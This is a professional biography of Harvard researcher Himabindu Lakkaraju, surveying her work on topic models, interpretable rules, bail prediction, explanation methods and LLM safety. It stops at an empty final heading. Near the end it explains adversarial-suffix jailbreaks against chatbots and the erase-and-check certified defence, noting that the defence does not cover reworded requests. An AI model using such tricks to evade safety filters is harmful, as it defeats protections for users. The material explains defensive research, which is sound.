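# Himabindu Lakkaraju: a professional biography

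## Who is Himabindu Lakkaraju, and how did she enter machine learning?

Himabindu (Hima) Lakkaraju is a computer scientist at Harvard University. She studies whether people can understand machine learning models and whether they have good reason to rely on them. She holds appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science, leads the AI4LIFE research group, and also has a post at Google.

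Her work has readers well outside computer science, partly because she applies it to problems such as judges' bail decisions. A study she co-wrote on those decisions appeared in an economics journal and was covered in *The New York Times*. Within machine learning, she and her co-authors showed how to fool two popular methods for explaining a model's outputs. Her more recent papers deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and OpenAI featured one of these papers in the safety report, or system card, for its o1 model. In the November 2025 version of her CV, Lakkaraju reports 11,902 citations to her research. The dates below come from the same CV, except for the Google post.

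| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2008 – July 2010 | Master of Engineering, Indian Institute of Science, Bengaluru |
| July 2010 – July 2012 | Research engineer, IBM Research |
| 2011 | Best paper award, SIAM International Conference on Data Mining |
| September 2012 – September 2018 | Stanford University: master's degree (2015) and doctorate (2018) in computer science |
| Summer 2014 | Data Science for Social Good fellow, University of Chicago |
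| 2016 and 2017 | Intern, then visiting researcher, Microsoft Research |
| November 2018 – December 2019 | Postdoctoral fellow, Harvard |
| January 2020 | Assistant professor, Harvard |
| 2020 | Co-founds the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a community and set of resources for the field |
| 2025 | Sloan Research Fellowship |
| By 2026 | Additional post at Google |

### Black boxes and explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. The model is a program that a computer has fitted to records of past loans. The bank refuses an applicant based on the model's prediction, and the applicant asks why.

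The bank can answer easily if it uses an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. The model might be a short list of rules, and the rule that applied might be "refuse if the applicant missed two payments in the past year and earns less than $30,000". The applicant can then point out that one of those missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name.

The bank cannot get such an answer from many models. A black box model is one where people can't follow how the input leads to the output, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. The bank may then use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common method is to change the application slightly (a bit more income, a longer credit history), record how the model's score changes, and report which details affected it most. The report might identify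 a short credit history as the main factor.

That report can be wrong, because the model may rely heavily on the applicant's postcode without the method detecting it. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model computed, and an explanation with very little faithfulness can still sound convincing. These questions belong to trustworthy machine learning, the wider field of research on making models interpretable, fair, private, robust and safe, as well as accurate.

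Lakkaraju did not start there. She started with customer reviews.

### Customer reviews at the Indian Institute of Science

Lakkaraju entered the Indian Institute of Science in August 2008 to study computer science and automation, after ranking 32nd in India in that year's entrance examination for the subject. She worked on reviews with Chiranjib Bhattacharyya and Indrajit Bhattacharya, both at the institute, and Srujana Merugu of IBM Research India.

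Someone choosing a camera may face several hundred reviews of it. A star rating gives the overall verdict, but the buyer may care about the battery and not the flash. The task is therefore to identify which features of the product people discuss, which researchers call facets, and what opinion they express about each. Listing the facets by hand is tedious because the work has to be repeated for each type of product, such as cameras or hotels, and for each language, such as Hindi.

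A topic model is a statistical way round this. It treats each document as if it drew on a few hidden topics, each of which is a set of probabilities over words. A "battery" topic would give high probability to *charge*, *hours* and *power*. The computer uses only the words in the documents to infer topics that would make them likely. No one has to supply the topics or their names.

Earlier systems for reviews typically found the facets first, then the opinions, and then matched the two. Lakkaraju, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2011), in *Exploiting coherence for the simultaneous discovery of latent facets and associated sentiments*, proposed a series of models that do all of this at once, so that each part helps with the others. For example, recognising *blurry* as a complaint helps identify the facet under discussion, and knowing the facet helps interpret the next opinion word. The models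 use both the grammar of neighbouring words and links in meaning between words far apart in the review.

"Coherence" in the title refers to reviewers' tendency to stay on one facet, or one level of praise or complaint, before moving on. A standard topic model ignores word order, so it can't use this pattern. Suppose "Two full days without trouble" follows "The battery is excellent" in a review. The second sentence contains no obvious battery word, but a model with coherence carries the facet over from one passage to the next unless the words suggest a change of subject. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a chain in which each hidden label depends on the one before it.

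The models could also rank opinions from worst to best. Other methods needed seed words, a starter list such as *good* and *awful* that someone had to compile for each language and type of product. Lakkaraju and her co-authors used reviewers' star ratings instead, so the ranking works only where ratings exist.

Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that their models outperformed several of the best existing methods in tests on real reviews. The work won the best paper award at the SIAM International Conference on Data Mining (SDM11), held in Arizona in April 2011. The organisers listed Lakkaraju under IBM, where she had moved the previous July.

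*Extraction and grouping of feature words* (Arvindam, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2013), a patent from the same line of research, covers a way to pull feature words out of reviews and group them. Lakkaraju is one of its four inventors. The Indian Institute of Science and the German software company SAP own it. SAP's Indian arm had given Lakkaraju a research grant of 150,000 rupees for 2009–2010, which probably explains SAP's share. IBM had no part in the patent.

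### IBM Research and social media

Lakkaraju spent exactly two years at IBM Research as a research engineer. Her CV lists the location as Bengaluru and New York, but her papers from the period list only the Indian address.

She moved from studying reviews to studying social media posts, which are shorter and far more numerous. In a 2011 conference paper with Jitendra Ajmera, she worked on predicting how much attention posts on companies' brand pages attract. In another paper that year, with Angshu Rai and Merugu, she worked on news feeds, trying to pick out the few posts from a user's contacts that the user would care about. That paper used latent factor models, which describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers inferred from past activity and predict interest from how well the lists match. Online shops and film services make recommendations in much the same way.

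IBM also patented some of the work. *Enhancing knowledge bases using rich social media* (Ajmera, Godbole and colleagues, 2019) describes how to build a store of questions and answers from social media posts. Lakkaraju was again a co-inventor. The abstract of another 2019 patent with the same title describes taking a question from social media, checking whether it is legitimate and, if so, collecting all the answers and any media attached to them. That patent was filed in February 2012, so the patent office took almost seven years to grant it.

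IBM Research gave Lakkaraju its Eminence and Excellence Award in 2012 for outstanding research contributions. Her homepage also lists a Research Division Award from that year.

### What moves people to post

In the most ambitious paper of her IBM years, Lakkaraju returned to topic models and to her two collaborators at the Indian Institute of Science. The review models had not accounted for who wrote a review. In *Dynamic Multi-Relational Chinese Restaurant Process for Analyzing Influences on Users*, Lakkaraju, Bhattacharya and Bhattacharyya (2012) focused on the writer, studying what leads a person to post about one thing rather than another. They considered four influences: world events, events in the user's country, the user's friends, and the user's own tastes. The list came from a 2011 paper by Jaewon Yang and Jure Leskovec, and Leskovec became Lakkaraju's doctoral supervisor at Stanford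 soon afterwards.

The name in the title refers to a standard process in probability theory. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The chance of joining table *k* is proportional to *n*ₖ, the number of people already there, and the chance of starting a new table is proportional to a constant, α. Here the customers are posts and the tables are topics, so popular topics attract more posts, and the number of topics can grow instead of being fixed in advance.

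Lakkaraju and her co-authors changed whose posts count. To represent world events, *n*ₖ includes everybody's posts on topic *k*. For national events it includes only posts by users in the same country, for friends only posts by friends, and for personal taste only the user's own. Each user then has four weights that add up to one, which the paper calls the user's "personality", and the probability of a topic is the weighted average of the four results:

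P(topic *k*) = Σⱼ πⱼ Pⱼ(topic *k*)

where πⱼ is the user's weight for influence *j*, and Pⱼ is the probability that results from counting only the posts relevant to *j*.

For example, suppose α is 1 and users everywhere have written 60 posts on films, 30 on sport and 10 on politics, while this user's friends have written 2 on films and 8 on politics. Based on everyone's posts, the probability that the next post is about politics is 10/101, or about 10%. Based only on the friends' posts, it is 8/11, or about 73%. If the user gives equal weight to these two influences and none to the others, the probability is about 41%. The words of the post then shift this estimate.

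The "dynamic" part lets all this change over time. The model divides the data into periods and gives counts from earlier periods exponentially less weight as they age, so older trends fade. Users' weights and each topic's vocabulary change in the same way.

Fitting such a model to hundreds of millions of posts was difficult because the usual methods revisit every post many times. Lakkaraju and her co-authors processed the posts in batches of 35,000 and did not go back to old ones, accepting poorer estimates at the start. Seven parallel processes on a single eight-core machine labelled each batch, and a master process then reconsidered the new topics, since several processes might have created the same one.

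The data consisted of 360 million tweets from June to December 2009 and about 300,000 public Facebook posts. One test measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the words of posts outside its training data (lower is better). On Twitter the new model scored 1,188, compared with 1,583 for its closest rival, a topic model that tracks time but not relationships, and 2,932 for a plain topic model. Its topics also gave more accurate predictions of whether a user had written a given tweet (0.793, against 0.718 for the closest rival) and whether a user would comment on one (0.683 against 0.582).

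Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded that the model improves as it includes more relationships, but their figures only partly support this. In the version without time, adding the user's country to the other three influences improved perplexity but lowered accuracy in predicting comments, from 0.653 to 0.602 on Twitter and from 0.602 to 0.538 on Facebook. The full model did better than either version, presumably because it tracks time. They gave no result for a model with time but without country, so it is hard to say whether country helps predict comments at all.

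They found that most of the time users post according to their own tastes and their friends' interests. When Michael Jackson died at the end of June 2009, the influence of world events rose sharply and that of personal taste fell, before the surge slowly subsided. Influence within the country was markedly stronger in China than in the other four countries examined. The golfer Tiger Woods was first a topic of personal interest, then a national one, and finally a worldwide one.

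The paper also mistakenly lists the death of the actor Jeff Goldblum among the major events that the model detected in Australia and the United Kingdom in early July 2009. Goldblum had not died; the story was a hoax. Lakkaraju and her co-authors had checked their events against Google's search statistics, and the right words were among the top searches in those places. The model had correctly detected what people were talking about, but the check could not show whether the death had happened.

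Checking the model's output is a harder problem of the same kind, and it is central to the paper. The model assigns every post a label for the influence behind it, which amounts to a small explanation, for example that the user wrote the post because of friends. Lakkaraju and her co-authors acknowledged that the labels' accuracy is difficult to evaluate directly, since there is no record of why people wrote 360 million tweets. They looked at aggregate trends instead, and the trends made sense. The 2012 paper covers this difficulty in two sentences, but much of Lakkaraju's later research concerns explanations that make sense and are nonetheless false.

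Still, as in her later work, she was modelling how people judge and choose, and building models with parts that a person can read, such as a list of words for a topic or four weights for a user. But the review paper and the Twitter paper both measured success by performance against rival models, and nobody's loan or liberty depended on the output. She was not yet asking whether a person could spot a mistake in a model's output and overrule it.

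## What did she work on during her Stanford doctorate?

Lakkaraju took up that question at Stanford, but not immediately. Her supervisor, Leskovec, was known for research on networks and social data. Her thesis, *Human-centric machine learning* (2018), is about models that help people such as doctors and judges make decisions with serious consequences. In 2019, *MIT Technology Review* listed her among its 35 innovators under 35.

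### From Reddit titles to school records

Her first Stanford paper was still about social media. In *What's in a Name?* (2013), Lakkaraju, Julian McAuley and Leskovec examined how much a title contributes to a post's success on Reddit, a site where users vote on each other's posts. Because a popular post may simply have a better picture, they studied pictures that users had submitted several times, under different titles and in different communities. If the same picture does well once and badly the next time, the reason must be something other than the picture, such as the title, the community or the timing. Her later bail research relied on a similar comparison between judges.

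In the summer of 2014 she was a fellow at the University of Chicago's Data Science for Social Good programme, where she worked with its director, Rayid Ghani. Their team wanted to identify pupils at risk of not finishing high school on time, early enough for schools to help them. Two American school districts with about 200,000 pupils in total took part, and the work led to two papers in 2015. A district with enough counsellors for 100 pupils needs to know how many of the 100 pupils a model ranks as most at risk really need help, and the model's average accuracy over all pupils is a poor measure of this. The team therefore designed its measures of success with the schools.

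### Interpretable decision sets

A teacher who receives such a list will want to know why a pupil is on it. Models made of if-then rules can give a reason, and researchers often called any such model interpretable. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) set a higher standard in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, which was that a person should be able to tell from the rules which cases fall into which class.

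Decision lists, a common type of rule model, often fail this test. A decision list is a chain of rules joined by "else", so each rule applies only to cases that the earlier rules missed. A computer learned one list in the paper from medical records. The list's third rule is that people aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a certain level have diabetes. This rule applies only to people who are not at risk of depression and are not smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness, because the first two rules cover those groups. By the tenth rule, the reader has nine sets of exceptions to remember.

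Each rule in a decision set is a separate if-then statement with no "else", so the order of the rules makes no difference. If exactly one rule fits a patient, that rule gives the answer. If none fits, the model predicts the most common class, and if several conflict, it uses the one with the best record on the training data. In the experiments, the rules alone did not decide 14% to 22% of cases, so the model used one of these fallbacks.

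To find a good set *R*, the computer looks for the highest value of

λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + λ₂*f*₂(*R*) + … + λ₇*f*₇(*R*)

where each *f* scores one goal and each λ is a weight. Five of the goals concern readability: few rules, few conditions per rule, little overlap between rules that predict the same class, little overlap between rules that predict different classes, and at least one rule for every class, so that a rare cancer is not left out. The other two concern accuracy. One penalises a rule for every case it classifies wrongly, and the other rewards the set for every case that at least one rule gets right.

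Trying every possible set is out of the question, since 1,000 candidate rules can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Lakkaraju and her co-authors proved that the total score is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If *A* is part of a larger set *B*, then adding a rule *r* to *A* raises the score at least as much as adding it to *B*:

*f*(*A* ∪ {*r*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*r*}) − *f*(*B*)

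For example, a rule that correctly identifies 50 diabetics adds less if other rules have already identified 30 of them. An existing algorithm, smooth local search, works well on such functions. It starts with no rules, estimates the effect of adding or removing each one by trying it in many random sets, and keeps making changes until none helps enough. The better of two runs has an expected score of at least two-fifths of the best possible score.

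This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The overlap terms start at a large constant and decrease with each overlap, so a set with no rules gets the maximum score on them. If all seven weights were equal, that empty set would pass the two-fifths mark. The search is also slow. *PyIDS*, by Filip and Kliegr, describes a new version that runs up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original code.

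The experiments are better evidence. They covered 86,152 defendants on bail, 21,713 school pupils and 150,743 medical patients. The scores below measure how well each model separates the classes, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Bail | School | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 69.8 | 75.1 | 61.2 |
| Bayesian decision list | 67.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| Gradient boosting (50 trees, hard to read) | 71.2 | 77.2 | 64.2 |

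Decision sets scored 1.5 to 3 points below gradient boosting, though Lakkaraju and her co-authors described them as matching the best methods in accuracy. Part of the gap on the medical data came from the two goals that favour few and short rules. Without those goals, the score rose from 61.2 to 63.6, and the average rule grew from about three conditions to seven.

The user study involved 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, both learned from the medical data, and answered ten true-or-false questions about hypothetical patients. Students with the decision set got 97% of the answers right and averaged 28 seconds per answer, compared with 82% and 36 seconds for those with the list. The students also wrote descriptions of the patients with a given disease. With the decision set, 81% of the descriptions were correct,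 compared with only 17% with the list. Many students with the list forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones don't.

That is a large difference, but the two models contained different rules, so the missing "else" may not explain all of it. The participants also knew formal logic, which most doctors and judges have never studied. And the study measured whether people understood the model, not whether they made better decisions with it.

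### Rules for treatment

A doctor who can predict which patients will have an asthma attack still has to decide what to prescribe. Lakkaraju worked with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading advocate of interpretable models, on rules that recommend an action. In *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016) scored each set of recommendations by the average outcome minus the cost of the treatments and the cost of the tests needed to choose them, with a weight on each part. The conference version won a best paper award from INFORMS, an operations research society, in 2017.

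They went back to decision lists because the order of the rules is useful here. A patient who fits the first rule needs no further tests, so the low-cost questions can come first. Asking a patient's age had a cost of 1, while a methacholine test, which checks how sensitive the airways are, had a cost of 6. In the resulting list for asthma, only 8.23% of patients needed the methacholine test.

Medical records show what happened under the treatment a doctor chose, but not what would have happened under another. Lakkaraju and Rudin estimated the missing outcomes with a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of how patients respond with a model of how doctors choose. The estimate is sound if either model is correct, provided the doctors did not act on information missing from the records. The computer then built the list one rule at a time, much as a chess program explores moves, and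 dropped any partial list that could not beat the best one found so far.

On the bail data, the rules averaged 79.2 and the judges 69.4, on a scale where a violent crime scored 0 and a trouble-free release scored 100. On records of 60,048 asthma patients, the rules averaged 74.4 and the doctors 68.3. The rules also cost less than the human decisions in both cases. However, the scores are not fully comparable, because those for judges and doctors come from recorded outcomes, while those for the rules rely partly on predicted ones.

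The first rule for bail recommends unconditional release for women with a minor charge and no previous offences. A lawyer for a man in the same position could read that rule and object to it.

### Errors made with confidence

When a company keeps its model secret, a lawyer has no rules to read. Lakkaraju studied this situation as an intern at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2016, with Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Eric Horvitz. Most models give a confidence score with each answer, and a person can check the answers with low scores. The dangerous errors are those with high scores, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) called unknown unknowns in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*.

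Their example is a model trained to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures were black and none of the cats were, so colour alone separated them. The model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Their method looks for such errors without access to the model's workings or training data. It first sorts the confident answers into groups of similar cases and gives each group a short description. A person then checks the true label of one case from each group. Finding an error scores 1, minus a deduction for the person's time. To choose which group to sample next, the method adds each group's average score so far to a bonus that favors groups the person has rarely checked. Researchers call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play.

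In a test on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the method repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely checked white cats, which the model already classified correctly. It performed better than checking at random or checking the least confident answers first. But it works only if the errors cluster and the clusters can be distinguished using the available data. In three of their four tests, Lakkaraju and her co-authors created the clusters themselves by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. In the fourth, they trained a model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, which is closer to how such errors arise in practice.

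She returned to Microsoft as a visiting researcher in May and June 2017. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) proposed using small decision sets to describe how a black box behaves, a step towards her later research on explanations.

### The selective labels problem

The bail records used for the decision sets and the treatment rules cover only defendants whom a judge had released, so nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a model's predictions are hard to judge because the outcome is known only for cases that earlier decision-makers approved. Lenders face it too, because they can observe repayment only by people who got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that simple methods of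 handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fair lending or hiring over time.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Leskovec, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a method called contraction. It uses differences in leniency among judges to avoid filling the gap with the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. That assumption may be wrong because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that no record contains, such as a threat made in court.

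Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, and 11 of them fail to return. Would a model have made better choices than the strict judge?

Contraction starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, because all their outcomes are known. The strict judge's cases can't be used, because the model would release some of the 30 people who went to jail, and no one knows whether they would have returned. The model ranks the 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the 20 it rates riskiest, leaving 70, the same number the strict judge released. If 12 of those 20 failed to return, only 6 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 11.

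The strict judge may well have noticed things that the model could not. Any effect that had is already included in the 11, so the comparison is fair even though nobody recorded what the judge saw.

The method needs judges who differ in leniency and see similar cases, and it cannot test a model at a higher release rate than the most lenient judge's. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, identifies a further limit. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no outcome data for such defendants, and a model might wrongly rate them as safe. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest treating the judges' agreement as a label when there is reason to think it comes from expertise.

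### Bail decisions in New York

The same five researchers applied these ideas to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They used 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail. Their algorithm combined many small decision trees to predict who would fail to appear in court. New York law at the time required judges to consider only that risk. The algorithm used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

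The algorithm's predictions differed sharply from the judges' decisions in the highest-risk cases. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The researchers reached a similar conclusion using a technique called contraction. Because cases reached judges almost at random, they could start with the most lenient judges' decisions and use the algorithm to select additional defendants to jail. These selections prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges had prevented by jailing the same number of people.

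The best-known figures come from a different exercise, in which the algorithm decided every case. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. (The working paper by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) has 24.8% and 42.0%, which are still quoted.) In the paper, "crime" is shorthand for failing to appear in court, although the other categories, including violent crime, fell as well.

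These figures come from simulations that assume judges would follow the algorithm every time. No court jailed or released anyone on its advice. The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. The headline figures therefore depend on the assumption that the two groups would behave alike, which contraction avoids.

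Race was the other main concern. Without any constraint on race, the algorithm would have jailed a slightly larger share of Black defendants than the judges did. When the researchers required equal release rates for all racial groups, crime would still have fallen by about 23%. This suggests a city could have reduced racial disparities in jailing and kept nearly all of the gain.

### Objections to the bail study

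Critics can object that judges see things a computer doesn't, such as a defendant's manner or a supportive family in the courtroom, and that these might justify a release that looks reckless from the recorded facts. Besides using contraction, Kleinberg and colleagues answered this objection by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Decisions based on that model turned out better than the judges' own. If the unrecorded details had been helping the judges, the model should have done worse. It seems more likely that, on balance, those details misled them.

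Judges may also have aims that the algorithm leaves out. A judge might release a defendant who is likely to miss a court date because the defendant has a job and children, and a model that counts only missed dates would record this as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure, chiefly preventing violent crime and reducing racial inequality, and found gains on both. They could not answer the objection for family hardship, which was not in their data.

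Later research narrows it somewhat. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same number of New York decisions and asked whether judges were pursuing their aims consistently, given the risks. At least 32% of judges failed this test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Different values would not excuse those judges, but the finding does not settle whether an algorithm should replace them.

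*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* poses a stronger challenge to the racial results. It compares Black and white defendants in New York who were equally likely to commit misconduct if released. A machine learning algorithm recommended release for the white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher, even though it had no data on race. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors had compared release rates and jail populations across whole racial groups. An algorithm can meet a target for a whole group and still treat equally risky Black and white defendants differently, so their racial constraint does not rule out this kind of disparity.

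## How has her research developed at Harvard?

Near the end of her time at Stanford, Lakkaraju began describing black-box models with small sets of rules. After arriving at Harvard in November 2018, she studied whether people should trust such descriptions. In two papers from 2020, she and her co-authors showed that a developer could manipulate popular explanation methods to hide a model's bias. Her next studies looked at what happens when people use these methods in good faith. From 2023 she worked increasingly on language models, which can generate their own explanations.

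### When explanations disagree

A data scientist can use several methods to find out why a model refused a loan. LIME fits a simple formula to how the model's output changes as details of the application change slightly. SHAP divides the prediction among the applicant's details using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as each detail changes. All of them score the importance of each detail, or feature.

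In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how often these methods conflict. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought that the raw scores were not comparable because each method calculates something different, so they compared the most important features, their order and the direction of their effect.

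Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

where *A* and *B* are the top *k* features according to two methods. Suppose LIME ranks income first, bankruptcy second and age third, while SHAP ranks bankruptcy first, income second and postcode third. They share two features out of three, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, so here it is zero. The other measures take account of direction, or compare the order of features that the user cares about.

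The team then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles and treated every word as a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP almost agreed about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001.

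Disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is wrong, and two methods that agree may share a mistake, so it matters how people choose between explanations. In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations. When they saw a conflict, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look odd.

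Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary choices or no method, a figure that appears to be based on these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations one of the goals in training a model. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but it would not guarantee that the explanations were faithful.

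### TalkToModel

Unlike a data scientist, a nurse who wants to question a diabetes model probably does not know which methods exist. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets people ask questions in ordinary English. Lakkaraju was one of the paper's two senior authors.

The nurse might ask what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what would change if their body mass index rose by 10. A language model translates the question into commands to select the patients over 30, add 10 to their index, and run the diabetes model. The system carries out the commands and puts the results into sentences that its designers wrote in advance. Because the language model only translates the question, it cannot invent the answer. In the paper's example, the share of patients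 predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

TalkToModel also chooses between conflicting explanations. It runs SHAP and several versions of LIME, adds small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest, and measures how far the prediction moves. For a patient *x* and a model *f*, each explanation's score is

Σₖ average |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + noise in the top *k* features)|

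with *k* running from 1 to half the number of features. If an explanation has found the features that matter, disturbing them should move the prediction a lot. The system picks the explanation with the highest score, which is at least a more principled choice than a favourite algorithm.

For the user study, the team recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the subject. Each answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular point-and-click dashboard.

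| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

About 73% of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard, compared with 54% of the machine learning group. One member of that group preferred to look at the data in person.

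The questions were of the form "Is glucose more important than age for this prediction?", and participants could find the answer with either tool. The study therefore shows that people found information faster and more accurately by asking for it. It did not test whether they could tell when the diabetes model was wrong, which a nurse would most need to know. The translation step can also fail. In a separate test on reworded questions about diabetes, the best language model produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time. The system's replies restate the patient group and the change it applied, so an attentive user may notice a misunderstanding.

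### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, Lakkaraju's co-author on the treatment rules, thinks that explaining black boxes is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions. She argued this in a 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article whose title begins "Stop explaining black box machine learning models".

Rudin argues that a simple explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation instead of the black box. If the explanation matches for 90% of loan applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and an applicant has no way of knowing which group he is in. Rudin also argues that black boxes aren't worth the trouble for data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or credit histories, because a carefully built interpretable model is usually about as accurate.

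Lakkaraju's own papers contain evidence on both sides. Her decision sets scored slightly below a black box in all three tests. But in the disagreement study, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, matched the neural network's 84% accuracy on the defendants and was more accurate on loan applicants, at 74% to the network's 70%.

Lakkaraju made her case for explanations in a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, a research fellowship programme that supports her work. She expects tools for diagnosis or lending to be good enough to use but still make a significant number of mistakes. A doctor has to be able to overrule such a tool, and needs to know which factors led to its output to do so. The doctor or hospital also remains accountable if the treatment goes wrong.

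The interviewer raised the objection that people often make important decisions without giving reasons. She replied that it depends on the setting, since a hospital facing a lawsuit must account for its actions. She added that a tool can do more harm than one bad decision-maker because a whole state or country may adopt it.

These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't refute Rudin's argument, because an interpretable model would meet the same needs. The stronger reply is that users often have no interpretable model available. A doctor can't rewrite a product whose maker keeps its workings secret, and nobody has built a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

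### Erase-and-check

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get round the training by adding a string of nonsense to the request, and computers can find such strings automatically. One such attack, with strings only 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5. Defenders can learn to recognise a particular attack, but attackers then find another.

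*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence meant to work against future attacks as well as known ones. The method uses a safety filter, a program that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

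Suppose a harmful request of 14 tokens has six nonsense tokens after it, and *d* is 10. There are 11 versions to check: the full prompt and ten shorter ones. The version with six tokens erased is the original request, without the nonsense. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the six tokens were. In general, for a harmful request *P* and any added string α of at most *d* tokens,

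Pr(erase-and-check rejects *P* + α) ≥ Pr(the filter labels *P* harmful)

This is certified safety, a mathematical guarantee that a check still works against every attack of a stated kind and size. Researchers only have to measure the filter on ordinary harmful requests to get a lower limit on how well the method does under attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task, caught all 120 harmful requests it was tested on. The method also passed at least 97% of safe prompts.

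The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the nonsense. For the same 20-token prompt and the same limit, it is 11 if the nonsense comes at the end, 156 if it may be a single block anywhere in the prompt, and 616,666 if the tokens may be scattered freely. Even with the small filter and a limit of six scattered tokens, the method took about 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of attacks that always fooled the filter when the filter was used alone.

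More checks also mean more false alarms. For instance, "How do I shoot a portrait?" sounds more alarming without its last word. The team reduced false alarms by also training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter detects harmful requests. Llama 2 missed 8% of them even without an attack, and DistilBERT's perfect score came from requests in the same collection as its training examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, for example as a scene in a novel, because erasing parts of the reworded text can't recover the original.

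### Training on human preferences

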